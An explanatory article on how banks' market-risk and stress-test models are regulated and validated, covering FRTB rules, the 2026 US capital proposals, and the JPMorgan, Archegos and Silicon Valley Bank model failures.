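A bank can include a risk factor in its expected shortfall (ES) only if it has enough real prices for that factor, such as trades or firm quotes. The FRTB requires either at least 24 prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 in the year. Factors that fail this test are "non-modellable" and carry a separate capital charge.

For each such factor, the bank estimates the loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as the one behind its ES, over at least 20 days. If its supervisor doesn't accept the scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss. Apart from some risks specific to a single company, it then combines the losses with a formula that gives only limited credit for diversification:

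charge = √[(0.6 × sum of losses)² + 0.64 × sum of squared losses]

Ten factors with stress losses of $10 million each would require $65 million in capital. The requirement would be $32 million if the bank could treat the factors as independent and $100 million if it added the losses together.

SR 11-7 asked banks to document missing data and add controls. The FRTB imposes a capital charge for missing data, which gives a bank a reason either to find the data or to hold less of the asset. The charge is a rough measure of risk, though. An asset that rarely trades may be quite safe, and 24 prices from a calm year are weak evidence of how an asset would behave in a crash. Even Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who wants strict capital rules, would have softened the charge in his redraft of the US version, as Xiao reported in *Interest rate risk rules need more work, says Fed's Barr* (2025).

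### Calibrating to one crisis and surviving another

The FRTB's capital formula uses a past crisis to choose a model's numbers. Validating the model would require a crisis withheld from its builders.

Calibrating a model to a past crisis can help a great deal when the next crisis differs only in severity. For the portfolio whose volatility rose from 1% to 4%, a VaR calibrated to a year with 3% volatility would have cut expected exceptions over 250 days from about 70 to about ten.

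Calibrating to a stress year helps much less when the next crisis breaks a different assumption. Suppose the bank that hedged A with B calibrates to a year in which both assets had 3% volatility and a correlation of 0.9. Its worst loss within four units rises from $1.8 million to $5.4 million. If the next crisis has the same volatility but no correlation, the worst loss is $17 million, which the calibration misses because the hedge still worked in the stress year.

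A bank would validate the method by holding out 2008, picking a stress year from the remaining data, and comparing the resulting figure with its losses in 2008. For US mortgage securities, the remaining data would have contained no large national fall in house prices. The FRTB's backtests use VaR calibrated to the most recent year, so they never compare the stressed ES that determines capital with an actual outcome.

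The Committee can reply that a capital figure doesn't have to be a good forecast, and that it serves its purpose if it is much too high on most days and roughly sufficient in a crisis. That is a fair defence of the approach, but it also means that the figure is not evidence that the model works under stress.

### The same portfolio, different answers

Banks' models can produce very different capital requirements for identical positions, although the requirements should be similar. In an exercise published in 2013, the Basel Committee gave large banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the implied requirement ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. A second exercise that year found wider differences for more complex positions. In a similar exercise on loans, the Committee estimated that differences in banks' practices could move a bank's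 capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%.

The banks had all lived through the same market history, so bad luck with data can't explain much of the spread. They differed in how much of that history they used, how they weighted it and what they left out. Supervisors added to the spread by giving banks different multipliers, so the exercises overstate how much the models themselves differed. Still, an investor comparing two banks can't tell whether the one with the higher capital ratio is safer or has a more lenient model.

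The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps write and coordinate EU bank rules, repeats the comparison every year. In its reports from the early 2020s, banks' estimates differed more for stressed VaR than for ordinary VaR, and most for default losses. The measures that are harder to backtest therefore showed more disagreement.

### The case for relying less on models

An output floor is one way to limit the damage from a model that understates risk. Under the Basel standard of December 2017, a bank that uses models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total of its assets adjusted for risk, as if the standardised approaches applied throughout. Its official total can't be lower than 72.5% of the result. If its models produce $500 billion and the standardised approaches produce $1 trillion, the bank must use $725 billion.

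A leverage ratio divides a bank's highest-quality capital by its total exposures, without risk weights. The Basel minimum is 3%. That minimum would have required UBS to hold $1.5 billion of capital against its $50 billion of super senior slices, regardless of its models' results. The capital would have covered only a small part of the bank's losses on the slices, but the requirement would have made low-yielding AAA slices less attractive to hold.

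Haldane and his Bank of England colleague Vasileios Madouros made the best-known argument for simplicity in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, without calculating air resistance or spin. Haldane and Madouros argued that simple rules can also do better in finance, because a complex rule fitted to a short history captures a lot of noise that won't recur. By then, the Basel accord had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600.

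They also looked at about 100 large banks before the crisis. The leverage ratio distinguished the banks that later failed or needed rescue from those that survived, but the risk-weighted capital ratio did not do so reliably. The sample is small and covers only one crisis. In many countries the leverage ratio was also not yet a binding requirement, so banks there had no reason to manage it. It could lose some of its predictive value once capital requirements depend on it.

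A third route is to require more capital, so that measurement errors matter less. In the speech *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026), Barr cites an estimate by economists at the International Monetary Fund that capital of 15% to 23% of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed the bank losses in most past crises in advanced economies. Because this capital is measured against risk-weighted assets, someone still has to set the risk weights.

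### Simple rules are models too

A leverage ratio treats every dollar of assets as equally risky. At 3%, a bank needs $3 million of capital for $100 million of Treasury bills and the same amount for $100 million of loans to financially weak companies. If the leverage ratio is the binding requirement, the bank can earn more by swapping the bills for the loans, without needing extra capital.

US regulators came to think that their leverage rule was having effects of this kind. In November 2025 they eased it for the largest banks so that it would act as a backstop and no longer discourage low-risk business such as trading in Treasuries, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Certain Regulatory Capital Standards* (2025). The change took effect on 1 April 2026, and by October Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was reporting that banks had used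 the extra room to hold more Treasuries, according to Campbell's *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (2026). Her report supports the claim that the old rule had held banks back, but it doesn't show that the new rule is strong enough, and Barr argues that regulators have weakened the backstop.

The standardised approach to market risk contains many more assumptions, including the size of each shock and the correlation between each pair of risk factors. The Basel Committee knew that the correlations might be wrong, so banks calculate the charge three times, with medium, high and low correlations, and use the largest result. The low case reduces a prescribed correlation of 0.9 to 0.8. The worst loss on the hedged pair would then rise from $1.8 million to $2.5 million, still far less than the $5.7 million the bank could lose if the correlation fell to zero.

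Errors in a shared model also affect every bank at once. If the rules treat an asset as safer than it is, all banks have a reason to buy it, and they may later have to sell it at the same time. OFHEO's stress test was a standardised model of this kind, and publishing every coefficient made it very slow to change.

A simple leverage ratio and complex risk weights are more useful together than either is alone. The leverage ratio requires capital even against assets that the risk weights wrongly treat as safe. Risk weights raise the requirement when a bank swaps Treasury bills for risky loans, which the leverage ratio doesn't do. This works only if both rules are strict enough that a bank can't ignore either.

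### The US proposals of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC proposed new capital rules to replace a stricter 2023 plan that had met strong opposition. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal six to one, with Barr dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The market risk part builds on the FRTB and would apply to any bank with enough trading activity, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). The standardised approach would be the default. A bank could use its own models only with supervisory approval for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

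The proposal combines the two approaches differently from Basel. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Barr objected that the proposal has no output floor and uses the standardised result as a cap on market risk capital. The table shows the difference, applying the Basel floor to market risk alone for simplicity.

| Bank's model | Standardised approach | Capital with the Basel floor | Capital under the US proposal |
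|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $100 million | $72.5 million | $40 million |
| $90 million | $100 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| $140 million | $100 million | $140 million | $100 million |

The cap might encourage more banks to build models, since a model could never raise their capital requirement. But it is the wrong response to uncertainty about models, because it lets a bank rely on its model when the result is low and disregard it when the result is high.

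The proposal would also reduce the charge for non-modellable risk factors. The largest banks would calculate their risk-weighted assets under one approach instead of the current two. Barr wanted to keep both calculations because they assess risk differently. The attribution test would have a three-year transition, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026).

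Barr calculates that the market risk changes and proposed changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests would together lower the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. That figure doesn't separate the two effects. Jones Day expects the stress test changes to substantially offset the effect of the new trading rules at some banks.

At the Federal Reserve's board meeting, supporters of the proposal argued that almost two decades of experience had shown that parts of the post-crisis rules might need recalibrating (*Open Board Meeting Transcript*, 2026). ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, called the proposal constructive but wanted further changes to align it with economic risk (*US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update*, 2026).

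In early December 2026 the rules were close to final but not yet adopted. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The board then scheduled one for 10 December, according to an investment newsletter, Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026). Gayed adds that the proposal would raise the threshold for market risk requirements from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities, so some banks with smaller trading businesses would become exempt.

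### The UK and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority announced in July 2025 that most of its version of the final Basel rules would start on 1 January 2027. It planned to delay the new rules on internal models for market risk until 1 January 2028.

The EU began phasing in the output floor in 2025, but it has held back on trading rules (FRTB) for fear of putting its banks at a disadvantage. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a measure that Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) described as a three-year delay. *Bruxelas suspende temporariamente regras de capital de mercado* (Alves, 2026) instead reports that the FRTB stays in place, with a three-year cushion to prevent a sudden rise in requirements in 2027.

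The Commission was already planning permanent changes to match the US, as Wilkes reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (2026). Officials and banks discussed possible changes to the attribution test at a workshop in October, according to *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026). Dealers also want a new correlation parameter that recognises diversification across asset classes, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026). This parameter would restore some of the diversification credit that the Basel Committee withheld because nobody could reliably measure it.

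*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the temporary relief has done little to persuade European banks to use internal models. If few banks apply to use them, supervisors will run the FRTB's tests on few models, and the shocks and correlations that regulators chose for the standardised approach will determine most of the capital held against trading.

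## Did the post-crisis rules prevent further model failures?

Nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new VaR model for a portfolio that later lost about $6 billion. Credit Suisse lost nearly as much on a single client in 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Investigators later published long accounts of all three cases, including what each bank's risk measures had shown beforehand.

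### JPMorgan and the "London Whale"

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its London traders, whom competitors nicknamed the London Whale, held a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. In January 2012 the office's VaR rose above its limit. JPMorgan raised the limit temporarily while the office finished a new VaR model. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the new model halved the office's VaR at the end of January, from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not cut their positions, and they added to them over the next two months.

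The bank's model reviewers knew that staff ran the calculation by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that this could cause mistakes. Under pressure to finish quickly, they asked for little backtesting and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but it didn't. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts that the bank's own report on the loss found a formula error that lowered VaR. The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the measured volatility. For example, a rise from 2% to 2.2% is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum.

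That formula caused only part of the drop in VaR. The office had wanted a new model because it thought the old one exaggerated its risk, so some of the drop was intended. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The difference reflects both the formula and the intended reduction.

A validator could have found the error without imagining a crisis, by running one day's data through independent code. SR 11-7 also recommended running an old model alongside its replacement, and JPMorgan had results from both. The office should have waited when the results differed, but it treated the difference as a reason to adopt the new model quickly.

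The bank also had a better warning than VaR. A measure it calculated for capital purposes showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. According to the Senate subcommittee, a senior risk manager in the office dismissed this figure as "garbage". The figure was close to the actual loss, but this was partly luck, since the measure was meant to capture a very rare outcome. The office also broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

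Several people could have stopped the trades, but the office's risk committee seldom met, some of its risk managers didn't feel independent enough to object, and its chief risk officer was new to the job. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's judgment, execution and escalation that quarter poor. The bank could afford the mistake because it still made a record profit of about $21 billion that year.

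### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the family fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on shares through swaps with Credit Suisse and other banks. Each bank paid Archegos any gains on the shares, and Archegos paid the bank any losses. Archegos posted initial margin, a deposit to protect the bank if Archegos defaulted.

In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut the margin Archegos posted on its swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The bank set the margin in dollars when a swap began and didn't raise it if the shares went up. Suppose Archegos posts $7.5 million on a $100 million swap and the shares double. The position is now worth $200 million, the margin covers only 3.75% of it, and Archegos can withdraw its $100 million gain and use it to buy more. A 10% fall in the shares then produces a $20 million loss, which the bank can recover in full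 only if Archegos still has cash.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a committee of four directors and an outside law firm, describes two measures that staff used to limit this risk. The first, potential exposure, estimated the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. The second came from a stress scenario called "Severe Equity Crash".

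| Measure | Limit in 2020 | Reported in summer 2020 | Limit from early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | $20 million | Almost $530 million | $50 million |
| Stress scenario | $250 million | $828 million | $500 million |

Staff discounted the potential exposure figures because they no longer trusted the method after the bank changed it in January 2020. Their doubts may have been reasonable, but the bank then needed to fix or replace the model. Instead, the breach remained on a list for most of the year. The business side also argued for a milder stress scenario, called "Bad Week", and the risk department agreed. Even under that scenario, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit.

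The stress test was also badly suited to Archegos because it applied similar shocks across the whole market. Suppose a client owns $10 billion of a few shares and has sold short $4 billion of an index. If everything falls 20%, the client loses $2 billion on the shares and makes $800 million on the index, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If the few shares fall 40% while the index stays flat, it loses $4 billion. Credit Suisse had encouraged Archegos to add index shorts, which reduced the loss in the first scenario but not in the second.

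By March 2021 Archegos had $20 billion of positions in the swap business, four times as much as the next-largest client. The table shows how the extra margin under discussion shrank in the weeks before the default.

| Source of the figure | Extra margin |
|---|---|
| Engineers applying the margin rules already used for Archegos's other account | $3 billion |
| Gentler rules that the bank proposed to Archegos | About $1.3 billion |
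| Fallback request agreed by a senior oversight committee | $250 million |

The head of the unit that set margins had previously worked in sales and had covered Archegos for years. The directors found no evidence that he passed the $3 billion figure to the risk department. When risk staff suggested asking for $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Credit Suisse had the right to raise margin at three days' notice, but between 11 and 19 March it returned $2.4 billion that Archegos had on deposit above its required margin. Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply the following week. Archegos defaulted on 26 March, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

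Risk.net's *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse* suggests that dynamic margining and a $150,000 software change could have saved the bank $3 billion. The directors were more cautious, pointing out that Archegos would have had to agree to new terms. It might well have refused and taken its business elsewhere, but Credit Suisse would then have lost even less.

The bank had also just had a similar but smaller failure. In March 2020 it lost $214 million when another fund, Malachite, defaulted. Malachite's margin had also stayed fixed. The bank investigated and created the oversight committee in response. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, set no deadline for reducing the risk, and didn't return to the subject for more than five months.

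The case is weaker evidence about SR 11-7 than JPMorgan's because UK entities held the swaps, although staff in the US oversaw the business, according to the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The directors may also have had an interest in concluding that the bank's risk systems were good enough, since the board had paid for them. But the breaches are documented, and anyone could see that the $828 million figure was above $250 million, whether or not they trusted it.

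### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their cash. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the bank took in a surge of deposits when interest rates were low and put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when rates rise.

The bank used a model to estimate how a change in interest rates would affect its economic value, meaning the value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. The difficult input to estimate is how long customers will leave their money in the bank. Deposits that stay for years at low interest become more valuable to the bank as rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

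Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets and $180 billion of deposits, and therefore $20 billion of equity. The assets have a duration of four years, so they lose about 4% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. The table shows the effect of a two-point rise, depending on the duration the modeller assumes for the deposits.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Benefit from deposits | Net loss |
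|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | $16 billion | $12.6 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2 years | $16 billion | $7.2 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Zero (customers can leave at once) | $16 billion | None | $16 billion |

A bank can cut its estimated loss by more than half by assuming its deposits have a duration of three and a half years instead of two, even though it still owns the same bonds. Silicon Valley Bank lengthened its assumed deposit duration in April 2022, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis, and its measured risk fell. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The reviewers found the new assumption poorly supported because most of the deposits were recent and the bank had little history with similar customers. The bank also failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate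 whether it could meet withdrawals, and responded partly by making the tests' assumptions milder.

Federal Reserve supervisors could have required the bank to fix its interest-rate simulations, but they didn't issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021, although they repeatedly noted weak risk management, and they rated its liquidity strong. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. A later estimate put the cost to the federal deposit insurance fund at about $16 billion.

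The bank's standard test had already shown a breach under a moderate rise in rates, although the 2022 rise, the fastest in four decades, looks like an out-of-sample stress condition. The speed of the run was much harder to anticipate, because no large US bank had lost deposits that quickly before.

### Was a test missing, or did someone ignore the result?

| Case | Test that was missing or too weak | Result that staff set aside |
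|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Independent recalculation of the new VaR | The $6.3 billion estimate and the limit breaches |
| Credit Suisse | A fall in Archegos's few large holdings alone | Both exposure measures, for months |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Withdrawals of a quarter of deposits in a day | Breaches of its interest-rate limits and failed liquidity tests |

A better test might have made a difference at JPMorgan, because the false VaR figure helped the traders stay within their limit. At Credit Suisse, a stress scenario limited to Archegos's holdings would have produced a larger exposure figure, but managers who tolerated an exposure 26 times the limit would probably have tolerated a larger one. Silicon Valley Bank was worse than either, because its managers changed the model's assumptions to remove the warning.

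To guard against this, SR 11-7 had called for validators to have influence as well as skill. But examiners can check that a bank has a validation report much more easily than whether a junior analyst can overrule a profitable desk. In 2020, the analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left the unit responsible for margins. His supervisor agreed, and they raised their concerns with the unit, which told them it was making progress.

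These cases are hard to interpret as stories of ignored warnings because large banks produce so many risk reports that, after almost any loss, an investigator can find one that predicted it. Judging whether ignoring a breach was foolish at the time requires knowing how many similar breaches caused no loss. Credit Suisse's staff doubted the potential exposure figures for all clients, and the published account doesn't show how many other clients exceeded their limits without causing a loss. Doubt about one noisy measure is a reasonable excuse for ignoring it for a month, but a poor excuse at Credit Suisse, where a second measure showed the same problem and the position kept growing.

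### What the ECB found when it inspected the models

Three disasters can't show how good banks' models are in general. The best evidence on that comes from the *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) by the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Inspectors examined the models that these banks use to calculate their capital requirements. In 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, they made more than 5,000 findings, or about 25 per investigation.

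Around a third of these had an estimated material effect on a bank's capital requirement, governance or risk control, according to the ECB's Q&A on the review. Inspectors found serious weaknesses in the methods for VaR and stressed VaR. Almost every credit risk investigation found serious problems with estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults.

The ECB ordered the banks to correct the problems, and risk-weighted assets for the models it had investigated rose by 12%, or about €275 billion. GlobalCapital's *ECB* reported an expected fall of 0.71 percentage points in banks' main capital ratio. A rise of about 5% in a bank's total risk-weighted assets would lower a ratio of 15% by the same amount.

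Each of these banks already had its own validators and a supervisor's permission to use its models. More than a decade after the crisis, the models still noticeably understated risk, at least by the ECB's measure. The review was partly meant to make models consistent across banks, so some findings concerned differences between banks rather than errors, and nobody has compared the corrected figures with later losses. Still, it shows that an outside inspector with the power to impose changes can find much that internal validation has missed or let pass.

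### March 2020

The market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic tested banks' trading models. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses data that Federal Reserve Board economists collected from nine of the most important US banks. It reports 57 backtesting exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank, when about 0.6 would be normal. Losses linked to these exceptions totaled $6.3 billion, and credit and interest-rate trading contributed the most.

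To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran several standard models on a simple portfolio of US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds.

| Model | Exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, with coefficients from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH, with 2019 coefficients and data a week old | 11 |

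The banks' models did about as well as the best of these, on much more complicated portfolios. Abboud and colleagues concluded that the exceptions were due more to extraordinary markets than to defects in the models. They also concluded that market behaviour had shifted, because the GARCH coefficient on the latest surprise rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. But the two estimates have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11 and come from largely the same data, so chance could explain the difference.

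The comparison with the 2008 crisis also makes the models look somewhat better than it should. It sets the worst day of early 2020 against the 99th-percentile day of 2007 to 2009, and a three-year period contains seven or eight days worse than that. By this measure, the S&P 500's 12% fall in 2020 was twice as bad as the earlier crisis, but the index's worst day in 2008 was a fall of about 9%.

The main result holds up, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a bank can't be blamed for choosing a bad model if every standard model fails together. The bank's VaR was still wrong about ten times as often as it should have been. Abboud and colleagues also cite evidence that banks' desk-level VaR models were slow to reflect new information, a problem in 2007 as well.

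The banks came through March 2020 well, partly because clients traded heavily and the banks earned more from new trades during the day than they lost on positions held at the previous close. VaR measures losses only on those existing positions, so it leaves out the income from new trades. In 2008, by contrast, trading had dried up.

### The penalty that supervisors suspended

Under the backtesting rule, the exceptions of March 2020 would have added about $3.3 billion, or 9%, to US banks' market risk capital, but regulators prevented the increase. The OCC's *Bulletin 2020-47* (2020) records that certain banks could keep using their multiplier from the end of 2019. US regulators later excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March. The PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let UK banks offset the effect of new exceptions. Mondaq's *ECB Banking Supervision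 provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk* (2020) reported that the ECB lowered another part of its multiplier to compensate.

There was a good case for this relief. Higher capital requirements during the crash could have made it worse by leading banks to stop trading and lending. The Basel Committee had allowed for such leniency in 1996. But the backtest was the main automatic penalty for a VaR that was too low, and supervisors suspended it in the month when VaR was most clearly too low. A bank that expects the same relief next time has less reason to develop a model that responds quickly in a crash.

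### Exceptions since 2020

The counts below cover the roughly three dozen US banks that use their own models for market risk. They come from Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* and *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. If every bank's VaR were correct, the banks together would have about 22 exceptions per quarter.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
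| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | 7 or fewer |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

After President Trump's tariff announcement of 2 April 2025 threw markets into turmoil, there were 34 exceptions, only about one and a half times the number that correct models would produce. Headlines nevertheless made it sound like another breakdown. Quarters with seven or fewer exceptions were just as far below the number expected from a 99% VaR. The same pattern appeared in 1998 and 2008.

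This time supervisors let the penalty apply. JPMorgan's multiplier rose to 3.5 after its sixth exception in nine months, as Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR* reported. That article describes the penalty as billions of dollars of extra capital, but Risk.net's *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* shows that risk-weighted assets rose by $4.1 billion. At the 8% minimum ratio, that increase requires about $330 million of capital, a mild penalty for a bank of JPMorgan's size. Goldman Sachs's multiplier also rose above three, for the first time in more than a decade, after three exceptions in a single quarter, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*.

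BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank each had two VaR exceptions in April 2025, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. Two in a month is a lot for one bank, but two alone would not move either bank out of the Basel green zone.

### Prevented losses don't get a report

We can't tell from published cases whether model validation is very good or mediocre. The Archegos losses were widely reported, but when a validator persuades a bank to turn down a client like Archegos, nobody outside the bank hears about it, and even the bank can't be sure it avoided a loss. Suppose validation catches 97 of 100 dangerous errors and the other three turn into disasters. The public would see the same number of disasters if there had been only six dangerous errors and validation had caught half of them.

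These three cases are also a biased sample of the failures, because an ignored warning leaves emails and committee minutes that an investigator can quote, while a test that nobody thought of leaves no record. The share of failures in which someone ignored a result is therefore probably lower overall than among these three.

Archegos allows a rough comparison because several banks dealt with the same client. Nomura lost almost $3 billion and Morgan Stanley about $900 million, while Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank lost little or nothing. All of them faced the same falling shares in the same week, so large losses weren't inevitable. But the banks that avoided large losses mostly did so by selling sooner, and there is little public evidence on whether their exposure models were better than Credit Suisse's.

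## Who tests the supervisors' own stress-test models?

Supervisors also use models to judge how much capital banks need. The Federal Reserve's stress test sets part of the requirement for every large US bank, so one mistake in it could leave all of them short of capital at once. A Federal Reserve validation group, separate from the people who build the models, reviews them. Since 2012 a council of outside academics has also advised on the reviews. Peter Christoffersen, who proposed the test for clustered exceptions, was one of its first members. But for most of the test's history nobody outside the Federal Reserve could rerun the models, because it published descriptions of them but not the full equations.

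### The 2009 assessment

US supervisors ran the first test of this kind in early 2009, when investors didn't know which large banks were solvent. They examined 19 bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Supervisors estimated that these companies would lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened. They told ten of the companies to raise a total of about $75 billion, and published each company's results.

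The Treasury promised to supply any capital that private investors would not. That promise may have done as much to restore confidence as the estimates did. Congress made the test annual in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

### From a scenario to a capital buffer

Each year the Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical recession, lasting a little over two years, in which unemployment rises to at least 10% while interest rates and the prices of shares and property fall. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), banks with large trading or custody operations must also assume that their largest counterparty defaults.

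Separate models turn the scenario into losses and income for each bank. For many kinds of loan, the calculation is:

expected loss = chance of default × share lost after default × amount owed

If borrowers owe a bank $200 billion, 6% of them default and the bank loses 40% of what those borrowers owed, the loss is $4.8 billion. Other models estimate trading losses and revenue. The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data the banks report, so a bank can't improve its result by building a more favorable model.

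The table follows an invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, ignoring tax. Capital here means the highest-quality kind, mostly shareholders' equity.

| Item | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $60 billion | 12.0% |
| Loan losses | −$30 billion | −6.0% |
| Trading losses | −$8 billion | −1.6% |
| Revenue after expenses | +$25 billion | +5.0% |
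| Capital at the lowest point | $47 billion | 9.4% |

The bank's capital ratio falls by 2.6 percentage points. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula for the next step:

stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

If a year's dividends come to $3 billion, or 0.6%, the buffer is 3.2%. Adding the 4.5% minimum for all banks brings the requirement to 7.7%, or $38.5 billion. The eight largest and most connected US banks have a further surcharge. A bank that falls below its total requirement has to limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

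The projected fall is a small difference between large numbers, so it is very sensitive to errors in any of them. If the revenue model had produced $30 billion instead of $25 billion, the fall would have been 1.6 points. Adding dividends gives 2.2%, which is below the 2.5% floor, so the bank's buffer would have been 2.5%.

Something similar has happened in the actual tests. The projected fall for all the banks together shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, the smallest since the buffer began in 2020. The Levy Economics Institute attributes this to higher projected revenue, partly from higher long-term interest rates, and not to lower projected losses. Judging whether banks became safer over those two years therefore requires checking the revenue models as carefully as the loss models.

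### What can anyone check?

A hypothetical scenario never occurs exactly, so nobody can compare the projected losses directly with actual ones. The severe scenario of 2009 had unemployment averaging 8.9% that year, and the actual figure was 9.3%. But house prices in the scenario fell by 22%, while actual prices fell by less than 5%. If mortgage losses turned out lower than projected, the model could still have been right about the losses a 22% fall would cause.

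A fairer check is to run the model on what the economy actually did. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara did a version of this in *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (2017). European banks publish projected losses under an ordinary and a severe scenario, and the difference shows how sensitive each bank's projection is to the economy. Suppose a bank projects loan losses of 1% if output grows by 1%, and 3% if output shrinks by 3%. Each point of lost growth adds half a point of losses. If output then shrinks by 1%, the projections imply losses of 2%, which researchers can compare with the bank's actual losses.

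Philippon and colleagues found that projections adjusted this way were informative about actual losses and unbiased on average. This is encouraging, but European tests rely on banks' own models within limits set by supervisors, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to the Federal Reserve's tests. The check also works best when the actual economy falls between the two scenarios. It can't show whether losses would follow the same line in a slump as deep as the severe scenario.

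Without waiting for the next crisis, supervisors can also recalculate results with independent code, refit the loss models without the data from 2007 to 2009 and test how well the models predict losses in those years, and compare their projections with the banks' own. These checks can't show whether the next crisis will resemble the stress-test scenario.

### Why did tests before 2007 give no warning?

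Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were running stress tests of whole banking systems before the crisis. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the BIS, found in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012) that these tests had failed to identify the main weaknesses. In August 2008, for example, IMF staff wrote that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed in October.

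Borio and colleagues argue that a banking system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. During a credit boom, house prices are high, few borrowers default and banks report large profits. A stress test that starts from those figures makes banks look safer than they are, and the people who write the scenarios tend to think severe ones are implausible. The models also left out much of the damage that banks do to each other when they all sell assets or stop lending. Borio and colleagues conclude that such tests are poor early warnings in calm times and can make policymakers complacent, but are useful once a crisis has begun.

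*Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) had already examined more than 40 past banking crises. It fitted a simple forecasting model to each country's output and used the model's largest past error to construct a severe scenario. The actual slump was often deeper than that scenario. In many countries, growth had not been weak before the crisis, and output fell sharply only after the banks were in trouble. A test that starts with a recession and calculates the damage to banks would not capture crises in which the banks' trouble came first.

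The Federal Reserve has fixed part of this problem. Unemployment in its scenario always reaches at least 10%, so the recession is severe even after a long calm. But the Levy Economics Institute points out that interest rates in the scenario fall as unemployment rises, which leaves out the type of recession in which inflation keeps rates high. As a result, the test counts the extra income banks earn from high rates, but not the full loss in value of their bonds, the kind of loss that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

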